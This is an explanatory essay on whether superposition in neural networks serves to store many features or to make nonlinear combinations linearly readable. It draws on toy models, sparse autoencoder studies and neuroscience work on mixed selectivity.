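# Does superposition in neural networks serve to store features or to make computed results linearly readable?

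## Features, overlapping directions and the two explanations

A neural network uses superposition when it represents features along directions that overlap but still allow each feature to be recovered. A feature is a property of the input ("this text is in French") or a quantity that the network computes from the input. A layer in superposition usually represents more features than it has dimensions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, motivates the idea with the puzzle that a network seems to represent millions of distinct concepts even though a layer has only thousands of dimensions.

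Interpretability researchers mostly explain overlapping feature directions as a way to fit many features into few dimensions. Neuroscientists found a similar-looking phenomenon in the cortex, where single neurons respond to mixtures of variables, but they explain that mixing as a way to let a very simple downstream circuit obtain combinations of those variables. Researchers sometimes conflate the two explanations, and separating them takes some vocabulary and a little linear algebra.

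### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of m numbers, called activations, one for each neuron in the layer, and m is the layer's width. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with m axes, one per neuron.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, think of features as directions in this space. Their familiar example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to "queen". "Gender" and "royalty" behave like arrows that one can add and subtract. When several features are present at once, their arrows add up. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of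 the field,

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i .$$

Here h is the vector of activations, f lists the values of the d features, and $w_i$, the i-th column of the matrix W, is the feature direction of feature i. When feature i is present, the layer adds $w_i$ to its activations in proportion to $f_i$. Only this step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input; "contains a dog", for example, is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on which quantities one takes to be the features. This dependence causes problems later on.

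A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's activations plus a constant. Researchers fit such sums, under the name of linear probes, to test whether a layer carries some property. A neuron in the next layer also computes one, before it applies its nonlinearity (often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). Suppose a readout with weights v aims at feature i. Leaving out the constant and any noise, it returns

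$$v\cdot h = (v\cdot w_i)\,f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (v\cdot w_j)\,f_j .$$

The term with $f_i$ is the signal. The sum over the other features is interference, the error they add because their directions overlap with the readout.

The simplest readout uses the feature's own direction, v = $w_i$. If all directions have length one, each other feature contributes its value times the inner product $w_i\cdot w_j$. This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The Gram matrix, $G = W^\top W$, contains all these inner products. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) explains that each feature can be read independently when the off-diagonal entries are zero, and that nonzero entries produce interference. A better choice of v can sometimes reduce the error without changing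 any feature direction, so the Gram matrix describes the geometry but doesn't determine how accurate the best readout would be.

### Three drawings on a sheet of paper

The activations of a layer with two neurons can be plotted as points on a sheet of paper, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical. If the feature "French" lies along the horizontal axis and "mentions a dog" along the vertical, each neuron responds to one feature, and anyone who records from the neurons can see which feature each one responds to.

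If we rotate both arrows by 45 degrees, "French" points up and to the right, at (0.71, 0.71), and "dog" points up and to the left, at (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 2 now responds to both French text and dogs. Interpretability researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. But the layer still has as many dimensions as features, and the arrows are still at right angles (their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0), so the features don't interfere. The readout 0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2 returns the value of "French" exactly, whatever the value of "dog".

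A crowded layer can be pictured as five unit-length arrows in a plane, one for each feature, evenly spaced at 72 degrees. The inner product of two neighbours is about 0.31, and that of two non-neighbours is about −0.81. If feature 1 is absent and one of its neighbours is present with value 1, the simple readout for feature 1 gives 0.31 instead of 0. With both neighbours present, it gives 0.62. A lone non-neighbour gives −0.81, which a ReLU would correct to 0. The five arrows cannot all be at right angles to each other, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. The layer remains usable only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. The number active at once is written k.

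*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes the same distinction in its formal definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other, and if a single decoder recovers the value of each to within a stated tolerance. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition. The pentagon meets both conditions if its features are sparse enough. If all five features are instead active on every input, each with an independent value between 0 and 1, the same arrows fail the recovery condition at any reasonably strict tolerance, because two activations can't determine five such numbers.

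A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition, even under stricter definitions of polysemanticity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, a neuron counts as polysemantic only if changing its activation also changes the model's behaviour on both concepts. A neuron in the rotated layer could easily meet that definition, because changing its activation changes both features.

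According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from crowding and how much from rotation or the accidents of training. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues for distinguishing superposition from neuron polysemanticity, but its author expects superposition to cause a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe and has not demonstrated an alternative cause in a real model.

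The same post contains a small example that points towards the neuroscientists' answer. Train a network with four neurons to output the product of two independent numbers, x and y. A convenient route is the identity

$$xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right],$$

because a ReLU neuron acts on a weighted sum of its inputs, and a few such neurons can approximate the square of x + y or of x − y. So each neuron mixes x with y. There are two features and four neurons, and no shortage of room. The neurons mix because the calculation goes through mixtures. (One could object that x + y and x − y were the natural features all along, as the author concedes.)

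### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists call a neuron's response to several variables mixed selectivity, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats this as their usual name for polysemanticity. But the neuroscience vocabulary is finer, and *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three cases. Suppose an image varies in orientation and contrast. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one of these variables, and a neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to a weighted sum of them. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity responds to both in a way that no weighted sum reproduces, for instance by firing only when a vertical orientation and a high contrast occur together.

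The neurons of the rotated layer and the pentagon both have linear mixed selectivity. Wherever h = Wf holds exactly, every neuron is a weighted sum of the features in f, so a linear readout of the neurons is also a weighted sum of those features. Overlap alone therefore cannot make a nonlinear function of the features linearly readable.

This matters for derived features, which are nonlinear functions of other features. The standard examples are AND, which is on when two features are both on, and XOR, which is on when exactly one of them is. Let a and b be two features with values 0 or 1, each with its own neuron. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square. XOR puts opposite corners into the same class, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear readout fails even if a threshold follows it. (AND is easier: a line can cut off one corner,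 so a threshold on a + b suffices, although no weighted sum equals AND at all four corners.)

If a third neuron responds to a weighted sum of a and b, the square tilts in three-dimensional space but stays flat, as Tye and colleagues explain, and a linear readout still cannot compute XOR. If the neuron instead responds to a AND b, it lifts one corner off the plane. The four points then form a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate them into any two groups. The readout for XOR is a + b − 2(a AND b), which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs.

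### The storage account and the readout account

On the storage account, a network uses overlapping directions to fit more features into a given width. Elhage and colleagues, who call their version the superposition hypothesis, propose that a trained network noisily simulates a much larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, but the interference stays low because each feature is rarely active. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes this kind of sharing as "a compression trick we would like to undo", because the features are conceptually independent and the network has only packed them together. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, are the main tool for undoing it.

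On the readout account, a network mixes features so that later layers can obtain nonlinear functions of them with a linear readout. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that the retina already contains all the information needed to recognise an object, but extracting it takes something as elaborate as the visual system. So a population of neurons has to encode information in a form that a simple downstream circuit can use. They add that a population of highly specialised neurons could encode everything relevant to a task and still be of limited use to a linear readout, for the reason that the square and the tetrahedron illustrate.

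Both accounts involve linear readout, which is one reason people confuse them. On the storage account, the readout returns the features themselves, typically with a ReLU afterwards to remove small interference, whereas on the readout account it returns derived features. If superposition serves storage, the arrangement of the directions should depend on how many features must fit in the available width and how often they occur together. If it serves readout, the arrangement should depend on which functions the later layers need, so changing the task should change the geometry even when the inputs stay the same.

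The two goals can also conflict. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2014), a theoretical study of how neurons encode several objects at once, cautions that mixed selectivity is not always beneficial. Shi and colleagues note that mixing can make more classifications possible while making the original stimuli harder to recover.

Superposition and nonlinear mixing can each occur without the other. The pentagon has superposition without nonlinear mixing, and the reverse is true of the three neurons for a, b and a AND b. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites growing evidence of mixed selectivity as motivation for assuming superposition, but evidence of mixing is weak support for that assumption. The paper lists the assumption among its limitations and calls it testable, which seems right.

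There is a harder complication, and it comes from the choice of features. With a and b equal to 0 or 1, the response of any neuron that depends on them has the form $c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 b + c_3 ab$, where the product ab is simply a AND b. So a researcher can always add ab to the list of features, and the layer then fits h = Wf again, up to a constant. What a neuroscientist describes as two variables mixed nonlinearly, an interpretability researcher can describe as three features represented linearly. In the AND example the three directions come out perpendicular. Replace the third neuron by one that responds to a OR b, which equals a + b − ab, and they don't:

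| Feature | Neuron 1 (a) | Neuron 2 (b) | Neuron 3 (a OR b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each row is a feature direction, and every pair has a nonzero inner product, so the layer meets the formal definition of superposition. But the layer has three dimensions for three features, each feature can be recovered exactly, and XOR can be read linearly as 2(a OR b) − a − b. A shortage of dimensions therefore doesn't explain the overlap and can't be inferred from it.

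Both accounts can hold in the same network, because a layer may have more features to store than neurons and also compute new features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that output the absolute values of many features while sharing neurons among them. This is a simple case of computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more derived features than it has neurons. The useful question for a given layer is therefore how much of the overlap each account explains.

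### What a list of features would explain

If the storage account is right about a layer, undoing the compression yields a list of features, and that list is most of what there is to know about the layer. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* takes this optimistic view, arguing that superposition makes it possible to extract interpretable representations from otherwise opaque networks. If the readout account is right, a list of the original features doesn't explain why they are arranged as they are. Someone who knows that a layer carries a and b still doesn't know whether the next layer can read their XOR or uses it.

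Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raise a version of this worry in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which help to describe the statistics of a layer, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes. A sparse autoencoder might list "red" and "square" as separate features, or "red square" as one. In the discussion under the post, the researchers say that an autoencoder trained on a single layer can't show which version the rest of the network uses.

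One commenter replied that this matters little, because the autoencoder has found the right features, only broken down differently, and one may be able to reconstruct the network's own version from its later computation. The authors answered that the same defence would apply to the raw neurons, which represent the activations exactly, and that this reconstruction is the whole task. The commenter then argued that the combined effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers give the effect of "red", and that recognisable concepts are in any case much easier to work with than raw neurons. That last point is hard to dispute, but the authors seem to have the stronger case if the aim is to learn how a network does its computation. They say that they have no conclusive argument, and other commenters suggested changing a feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes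 as expected, as a partial remedy.

The positions of the features may also carry information. Another post from Apollo Research, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, cites the finding that language models place the days of the week on a circle, in order. A need to save space could explain why these seven related features share a small subspace, but not why Tuesday sits between Monday and Wednesday. The post argues that such structure is likely very important for the model's computation, but the order could also come directly from the training text, in which neighbouring days may appear together more often.

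## The storage account and sparse autoencoders

The most direct evidence for the storage account comes from networks whose only task is storage. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of made-up features through a layer with fewer neurons than features and then reconstruct the list. They knew every feature in advance, so they could read the feature directions directly from the trained weights.

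### An autoencoder with too little room

Each input is a list f of d feature values. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes h = Wf, which has only m entries, fewer than d. It then reads out each feature along that feature's own direction, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average squared error

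$$\|f-\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f+b)\|^2 .$$

Elhage and colleagues also multiply each feature's share of the error by an importance $I_i$, because losing some features would hurt a real task more than losing others.

Without the ReLU, the outcome is simple. The network gives each of the m most important features its own perpendicular direction and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis (a standard way of compressing data) would. The reason shows in an approximate formula for the loss of this linear version:

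$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2 .$$

The first sum falls as the feature directions approach length one. The second sum measures interference and grows with any overlap between those directions, positive or negative. A linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

With the ReLU in place, take the inputs on which a single feature is active, with value 1. The interference term becomes

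$$\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i+b_j)^2 .$$

If the bias is zero and only one feature is active, a negative inner product between two feature directions causes no error, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero. A negative bias can do the same for a small positive overlap. Errors return when several features are active at once, so overlap helps only if that happens rarely.

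### Sparsity, importance and shapes

Elhage and colleagues first show this with five features of unequal importance and two neurons. When all the features are active on every input, the two most important ones get perpendicular directions and the network doesn't represent the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, the four most important form two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions, and the fifth is still not represented. At 90%, all five are represented and form the pentagon described earlier. In a larger run with 20 features and five neurons, overlap begins among the less important features and spreads to the most important ones only as sparsity increases further.

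The switch between strategies is abrupt. To isolate it, Elhage and colleagues gave networks two features and one neuron, and varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. Depending on these settings, the network drops the second feature, gives it the whole neuron, or stores the two with opposite signs. A calculation comparing these three layouts also produced sharp boundaries, but it left out at least one possibility. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the paper, calculated the loss exactly for a version without biases and found a further regime, in which two features that are both important and often active can end up pointing the same way, so that the network confuses them.

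When all features are equally important and equally sparse, they form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measure these with feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{G_{ii}^2}{\sum_j G_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $G_{ij}=w_i\cdot w_j$ is an entry of the Gram matrix, and the sum includes feature i itself. If all the arrows have length one, the numerator is 1 and the denominator measures how many features share the direction of feature i. For a pentagon of unit-length arrows, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)², or about 2.5, so each feature has two fifths of a dimension, as expected when five features share a plane equally.

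| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Inner products between features | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on its own | 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

In networks with 400 features and 30 neurons, the dimensionalities clustered at these fractions as the sparsity changed. Antipodal pairs were especially common and persisted over a wide range of sparsities. The larger layouts consisted of small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape.

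Most of the shapes in the table have only negative inner products, which a ReLU can remove completely when one feature is active. The pentagon is an exception. A bias of −0.31 removes the reading caused by a single active neighbour with value 1, but it also lowers the reading of an active feature from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks have longer arrows, which compensates for this. The other shapes have a drawback too. If all three features of a triangle are active with equal values, their arrows cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

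The arrangement also depends on how often each feature occurs, as the storage account predicts. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon whose features were each active on 5% of inputs and then made one of them rarer. The other four arrows moved into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best layout changed to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out. (Correlations between features change the layout as well.)

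These experiments show that a need for storage is enough to produce superposition. They can't show that storage explains overlap in networks trained for other tasks, because these models were trained only to reconstruct the original features. The particular shapes may not generalise either. Elhage and colleagues suspect the shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues describe a related model, with a quadratic objective, in which many features share one large block of dimensions instead.

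### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a neuron stores two features well but a linear readout recovers them poorly. The two features are independent, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the neuron stores them as h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The table below shows the results for the four possible inputs when p = 0.05, and its last column gives the best linear estimate of f₁, which is 0.05 + 0.5h.

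| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of f₁, f₂ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder fails only on the last row, where it misses both features. Its expected squared error is 2p² = 0.005. The obvious alternative is to store f₁ perfectly and always read f₂ as zero, which has an error of p = 0.05, ten times as much. (Guessing the average, 0.05, for the missing feature improves this only to 0.0475.)

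R² is the share of a feature's variance that a readout explains. The ReLU decoder reaches an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 here and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear readout reaches 0.5 for each feature, however rare the features are. Its total error over the two features is 0.0475, the same as for storing one feature and guessing the average of the other. So the advantage of sharing the neuron comes entirely from the ReLU.

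Features derived from these two are even harder to recover. Their XOR is 1 both at h = 1 and at h = −1, so a linear readout does no better than a constant guess. Their AND is on only in the last row, where h has the same value as when both features are off, so even a nonlinear decoder can't recover it. A layout that stores features very well can therefore be useless for reading out the combinations that matter on the readout account.

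A neuron in the next layer has its own ReLU, so the rest of the network can still use the two original features. A linear probe fitted to this layer would get a mediocre score, but that wouldn't mean the layer represents the features poorly.

### From stored features to a dictionary

In the toy model the experimenter knows W, but with a trained language model researchers can record only h. If the storage account is right, each h is a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list, and the task is to find the list. In the Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out that this is the classic problem of dictionary learning. Sparsity makes the problem solvable. A short vector can't by itself determine a longer one, but of the many ways to build h out of the available directions, very few use only a handful of them.

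A sparse autoencoder reverses the shape of the toy network. It takes the m activations, expands them into a much larger number of latents $z_i$, and rebuilds the activations from those:

$$z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h+s_i),\qquad \hat h=c+\sum_i z_i\,u_i .$$

The vector $u_i$ is the autoencoder's candidate for a feature direction, while $e_i$, $s_i$ and c are further weights and constants that it learns. In the version used by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimises the average of

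$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\,\|u_i\| .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active latent, with weight λ. Without the factor $\|u_i\|$, training could shrink all the $z_i$ and lengthen the $u_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else.

The pentagon shows how the penalty can favour the right directions. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild any point in the plane. But if one of the pentagon's arrows points right, the next arrow, at 72 degrees, has coordinates 0.31 and 0.95, and rebuilding it from those four latents incurs a penalty of 1.26. A latent pointing along that arrow rebuilds it with a penalty of 1. If the features mostly occur one at a time, the dictionary with the lowest penalty contains the five original arrows, which is the list the researcher wants.

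### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Before turning to sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition by making activations so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features. They explain this with an example in which four mutually exclusive, equally common features each predict a different next word, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects one feature, the network predicts that feature's word perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always assigns equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though no directions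 overlap. The objective used to train language models can therefore produce polysemantic neurons by itself, which is another reason not to infer superposition from them.

They then turned to a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind modern language models. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 closely. They judged the typical latent interpretable. Because the autoencoders were trained without information about how the activations affect the model's output, they could use those effects as a separate check on their interpretations. They remained agnostic about whether the model is really made of such features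 or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) pursued the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They took activations from halfway through the model and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Changing a latent's value could change the model's output in the expected way.

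Many of the latents were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. That leaves roughly 2.7 million working latents in the middle dictionary and 11.7 million in the largest, so an eightfold increase in size yielded about four times as many. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. They also found that the rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary had to be to have a latent for it. The storage account predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if larger dictionaries divided concepts more finely.

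The dictionaries established that one can find very many directions with recognisable meanings. They are much weaker evidence of how many things the model represents. Templeton and colleagues call their collection incomplete and say they lack a rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computation. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could consist of rare features or of something that isn't a sparse sum.

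### A theoretical case for enumeration

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give the most developed argument that such a list should exist and be recoverable in *From superposition to sparse codes*, later published as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. Their argument has three steps.

The argument begins with identifiability, the question of whether training has to recover the variables behind the data. Suppose hidden variables, such as "elephant" or "pink", generate images by a complicated process. Klindt and colleagues use a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about networks that classify images as well as possible. Under certain assumptions about the data, the activations of such a network are a linear function of the hidden variables. The network undoes the complicated process, except for a final linear mixing. To illustrate this, Klindt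 and colleagues added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture containing both.

Sparse coding then separates the mixed variables. If at most K of N variables are active at once, a layer of width on the order of K log(N/K) can in principle retain them all. For a million variables with 100 active, the formula gives about 920 dimensions, ignoring a constant factor.

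Nobody knows the true variables behind real data, so the final step tests interpretability instead. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of features, and they propose measuring interpretability with tasks such as finding the odd word out in a list. They cite earlier work in which precision on an interpretability test rose from 46% to 92% when researchers replaced ordinary compressed word vectors with sparse ones.

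The argument is weakest in moving from its first step to its second. As Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, but superposition matters when it has fewer. So the theorem doesn't cover the case sparse coding is supposed to solve. The interpretability test also has a problem, because the odd one out in "apple, orange, android" depends on whether one is thinking of fruit or phones.

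Researchers also disagree about how powerful a sparse autoencoder's encoder should be. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that the usual simple encoder can't achieve the best possible recovery of features, along with evidence that more powerful encoders do better. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because it is weak. It resembles a layer of the model, and they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model can't access. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A powerful encoder is better for finding out what a layer stores, while a weak one comes closer to showing what the next layer can use.

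Klindt and colleagues also mention a difficulty that bears directly on the readout account. If the activations for a scene are the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", then a blue triangle with a red square produces the same activations as a blue square with a red triangle. To distinguish the two scenes, the layer must represent more than the sum of the original features, for instance a derived feature for "blue and triangle".

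### The strong feature hypothesis

Anyone who treats a trained dictionary as the list of a layer's features relies on several assumptions:

- The activations are sums of feature contributions, with nothing important left over.
- Each feature has a single direction. Shi and colleagues report that some quantities in language models vary along curves instead, and that some concepts span several dimensions.
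- The activations determine the directions. A good reconstruction doesn't establish this, since different dictionaries can rebuild the same data.
- The encoder is able to find the right latents. (Networks with known features allow a direct test of this.)
- The sparsest description of the activations is also the one that the network uses.
- A person can understand each feature in isolation, usually from the inputs that activate it.

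In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, criticized the last two and the ambition behind the whole list. He accepts the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions, but questions the strong claim that they represent everything this way. If each direction also has one meaning that humans can understand, the strong claim implies that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely.

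Smith, like the Apollo researchers, worries that a large dictionary might learn a separate latent for each combination of colour and shape. If a network has six directions, for three colours and three shapes, the dictionary might learn nine latents. The training objective encourages this. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length one. With separate latents for "red" and "square", the penalty for a red square is 2. With a single "red square" latent, the penalty is 1.41, the length of the two directions' sum. Smith notes that a dictionary could even contain one latent for every data point, in which case we could learn nothing about the network from the dictionary's size.

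He also doubts that every internal variable has a meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input. One can understand it only by understanding the program. A network might have similar variables, and a researcher would find no pattern in the texts that activate them.

Smith's deepest objection borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a separate item. A chess player needs some representation of the board, but the rule for how a knight moves might exist only as a set of habits and procedures. Smith's other example is the chess program AlphaZero, which may choose a move because of a long search through possible continuations, so that no single internal variable contains the reason. This example gives his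 objection limited support, because AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls on a neural network, and the dispute is about what happens inside the network. Smith offers it as a proof that tacit computation is possible, and says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model.

A commenter on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* asked how an experiment could tell whether the hypothesis is false or is true but has unintelligible features. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the one-direction model would count against the hypothesis, and pointed to work on multidimensional features. He added that the strong version seems to predict that sufficiently large autoencoders converge on a set of true features, and that he knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models.

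None of this refutes the storage account as an explanation of overlap. A layer could pack thousands of features into overlapping directions and still do part of its work in ways that no list of directions captures. But the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one becomes harder to defend, because it needs a complete list. An incomplete list may be good enough for finding particular examples of worrying behaviour. In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong in the title. He still considered sparse autoencoders useful as exploratory tools that give an approximate picture of a model, but no longer saw them as a way to find its true variables.

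## The readout account and mixed selectivity

The readout account is about which combinations of a layer's features the next layer can use. We could not determine this even from a complete dictionary of the features. XOR of two bits is the smallest case in which what the next layer can use depends on how the neurons mix their inputs.

### XOR and one extra neuron

No linear readout of a and b gives XOR, as the square showed earlier, and this can also be proved with four inequalities. A readout computes $v_1a+v_2b+c$ and outputs 1 when this value is positive. For XOR, the value must be positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $v_1+c>0$ and $v_2+c>0$. Adding these gives $v_1+v_2+2c>0$. The value must not be positive at (0, 0) or (1, 1), so $c\le 0$ and $v_1+v_2+c\le 0$. Adding these gives $v_1+v_2+2c\le 0$, which contradicts the first sum, so no choice of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $c$ works.

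A third neuron that responds to a + b doesn't help, because giving it the weight $v_3$ just adds $v_3$ to both $v_1$ and $v_2$. A neuron for a AND b does help, and a ReLU neuron can compute it by first subtracting 1 from the sum:

| a, b | a + b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The third neuron now computes ab, and the last column is XOR. The bias matters as much as the ReLU. Without it, the neuron would compute ReLU(a + b), which is just a + b because the sum is never negative here.

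We can also count what a readout gains from the extra neuron. There are 16 ways to assign four cases to two classes. On the square formed by a and b alone, a linear readout with a threshold manages 14 of them: two that put every case in the same class, eight that single out one corner, and four that separate one side of the square from the opposite side. XOR and its negation are the two it misses. Once the points span three dimensions, it manages all 16. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 covers the general case. For P points in N dimensions, the number of splits a linear readout can make is at most

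$$2\sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{P-1}{i},$$

and it equals this number when the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). With P = 4, the formula gives 14 for N = 2 and 16 for N = 3.

The shortfall grows quickly with the number of variables. If each binary variable has its own neuron and nothing else is available, the counts are:

| Variables | Cases | Possible splits | Splits a linear readout can make |
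|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |

With four variables, a linear readout already can't make more than 97% of the splits. Nonlinear neurons can make these splits possible, but only if the neurons differ enough from each other. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) point out that if every neuron in a population has the same nonlinear component, adding more such neurons doesn't increase the dimensionality. Three bits have four nonlinear terms (ab, ac, bc and abc), and a linear readout can make all 256 splits only if the layer's neurons together cover all four terms.

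### What overlap alone cannot do

One line of algebra proves the earlier claim that overlap alone can't make a nonlinear function linearly readable. If h = Wf, a readout with weights v and constant c returns

$$v\cdot h+c=v\cdot(Wf)+c=(W^\top v)\cdot f+c .$$

The right-hand side is a linear readout of the features themselves, with weights $W^\top v$. This holds for every W, whatever the angles between the feature directions. It also holds for readouts with a threshold and for approximations, because the best linear estimate from h can't have a smaller error than the best linear estimate from f. Overlap can only reduce the set of available linear readouts. In the pentagon, for example, a readout has two free weights, one per neuron, instead of the five it would have if each feature had its own neuron.

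Neuroscientists would call this the equivalence of pure and linear mixed selectivity. Tye and colleagues say the two are completely equivalent for a linear readout if the geometry is the same. They add that pure selectivity uses less energy when activity can't be negative, as with firing rates. Linear mixing therefore needs an explanation other than linear readout, and a shortage of neurons is an obvious candidate.

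The result depends on which inputs occur and which features f includes, because both determine whether a function counts as nonlinear. If a and b are never on together, XOR equals a + b, so any layer that represents both features well makes it linearly readable. Adding ab to f also makes XOR a linear function of f, but in that case the nonlinear step happened earlier, when the network computed ab.

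So the readout account has to be about activations after a nonlinearity, such as

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Af+\beta),$$

where A contains the weights into the layer and β the biases. Here mixing does real work. A neuron that receives only one binary feature has only two possible responses, and any function with two possible inputs is linear in that input, up to a constant. To obtain ab, at least one neuron must receive both a and b.

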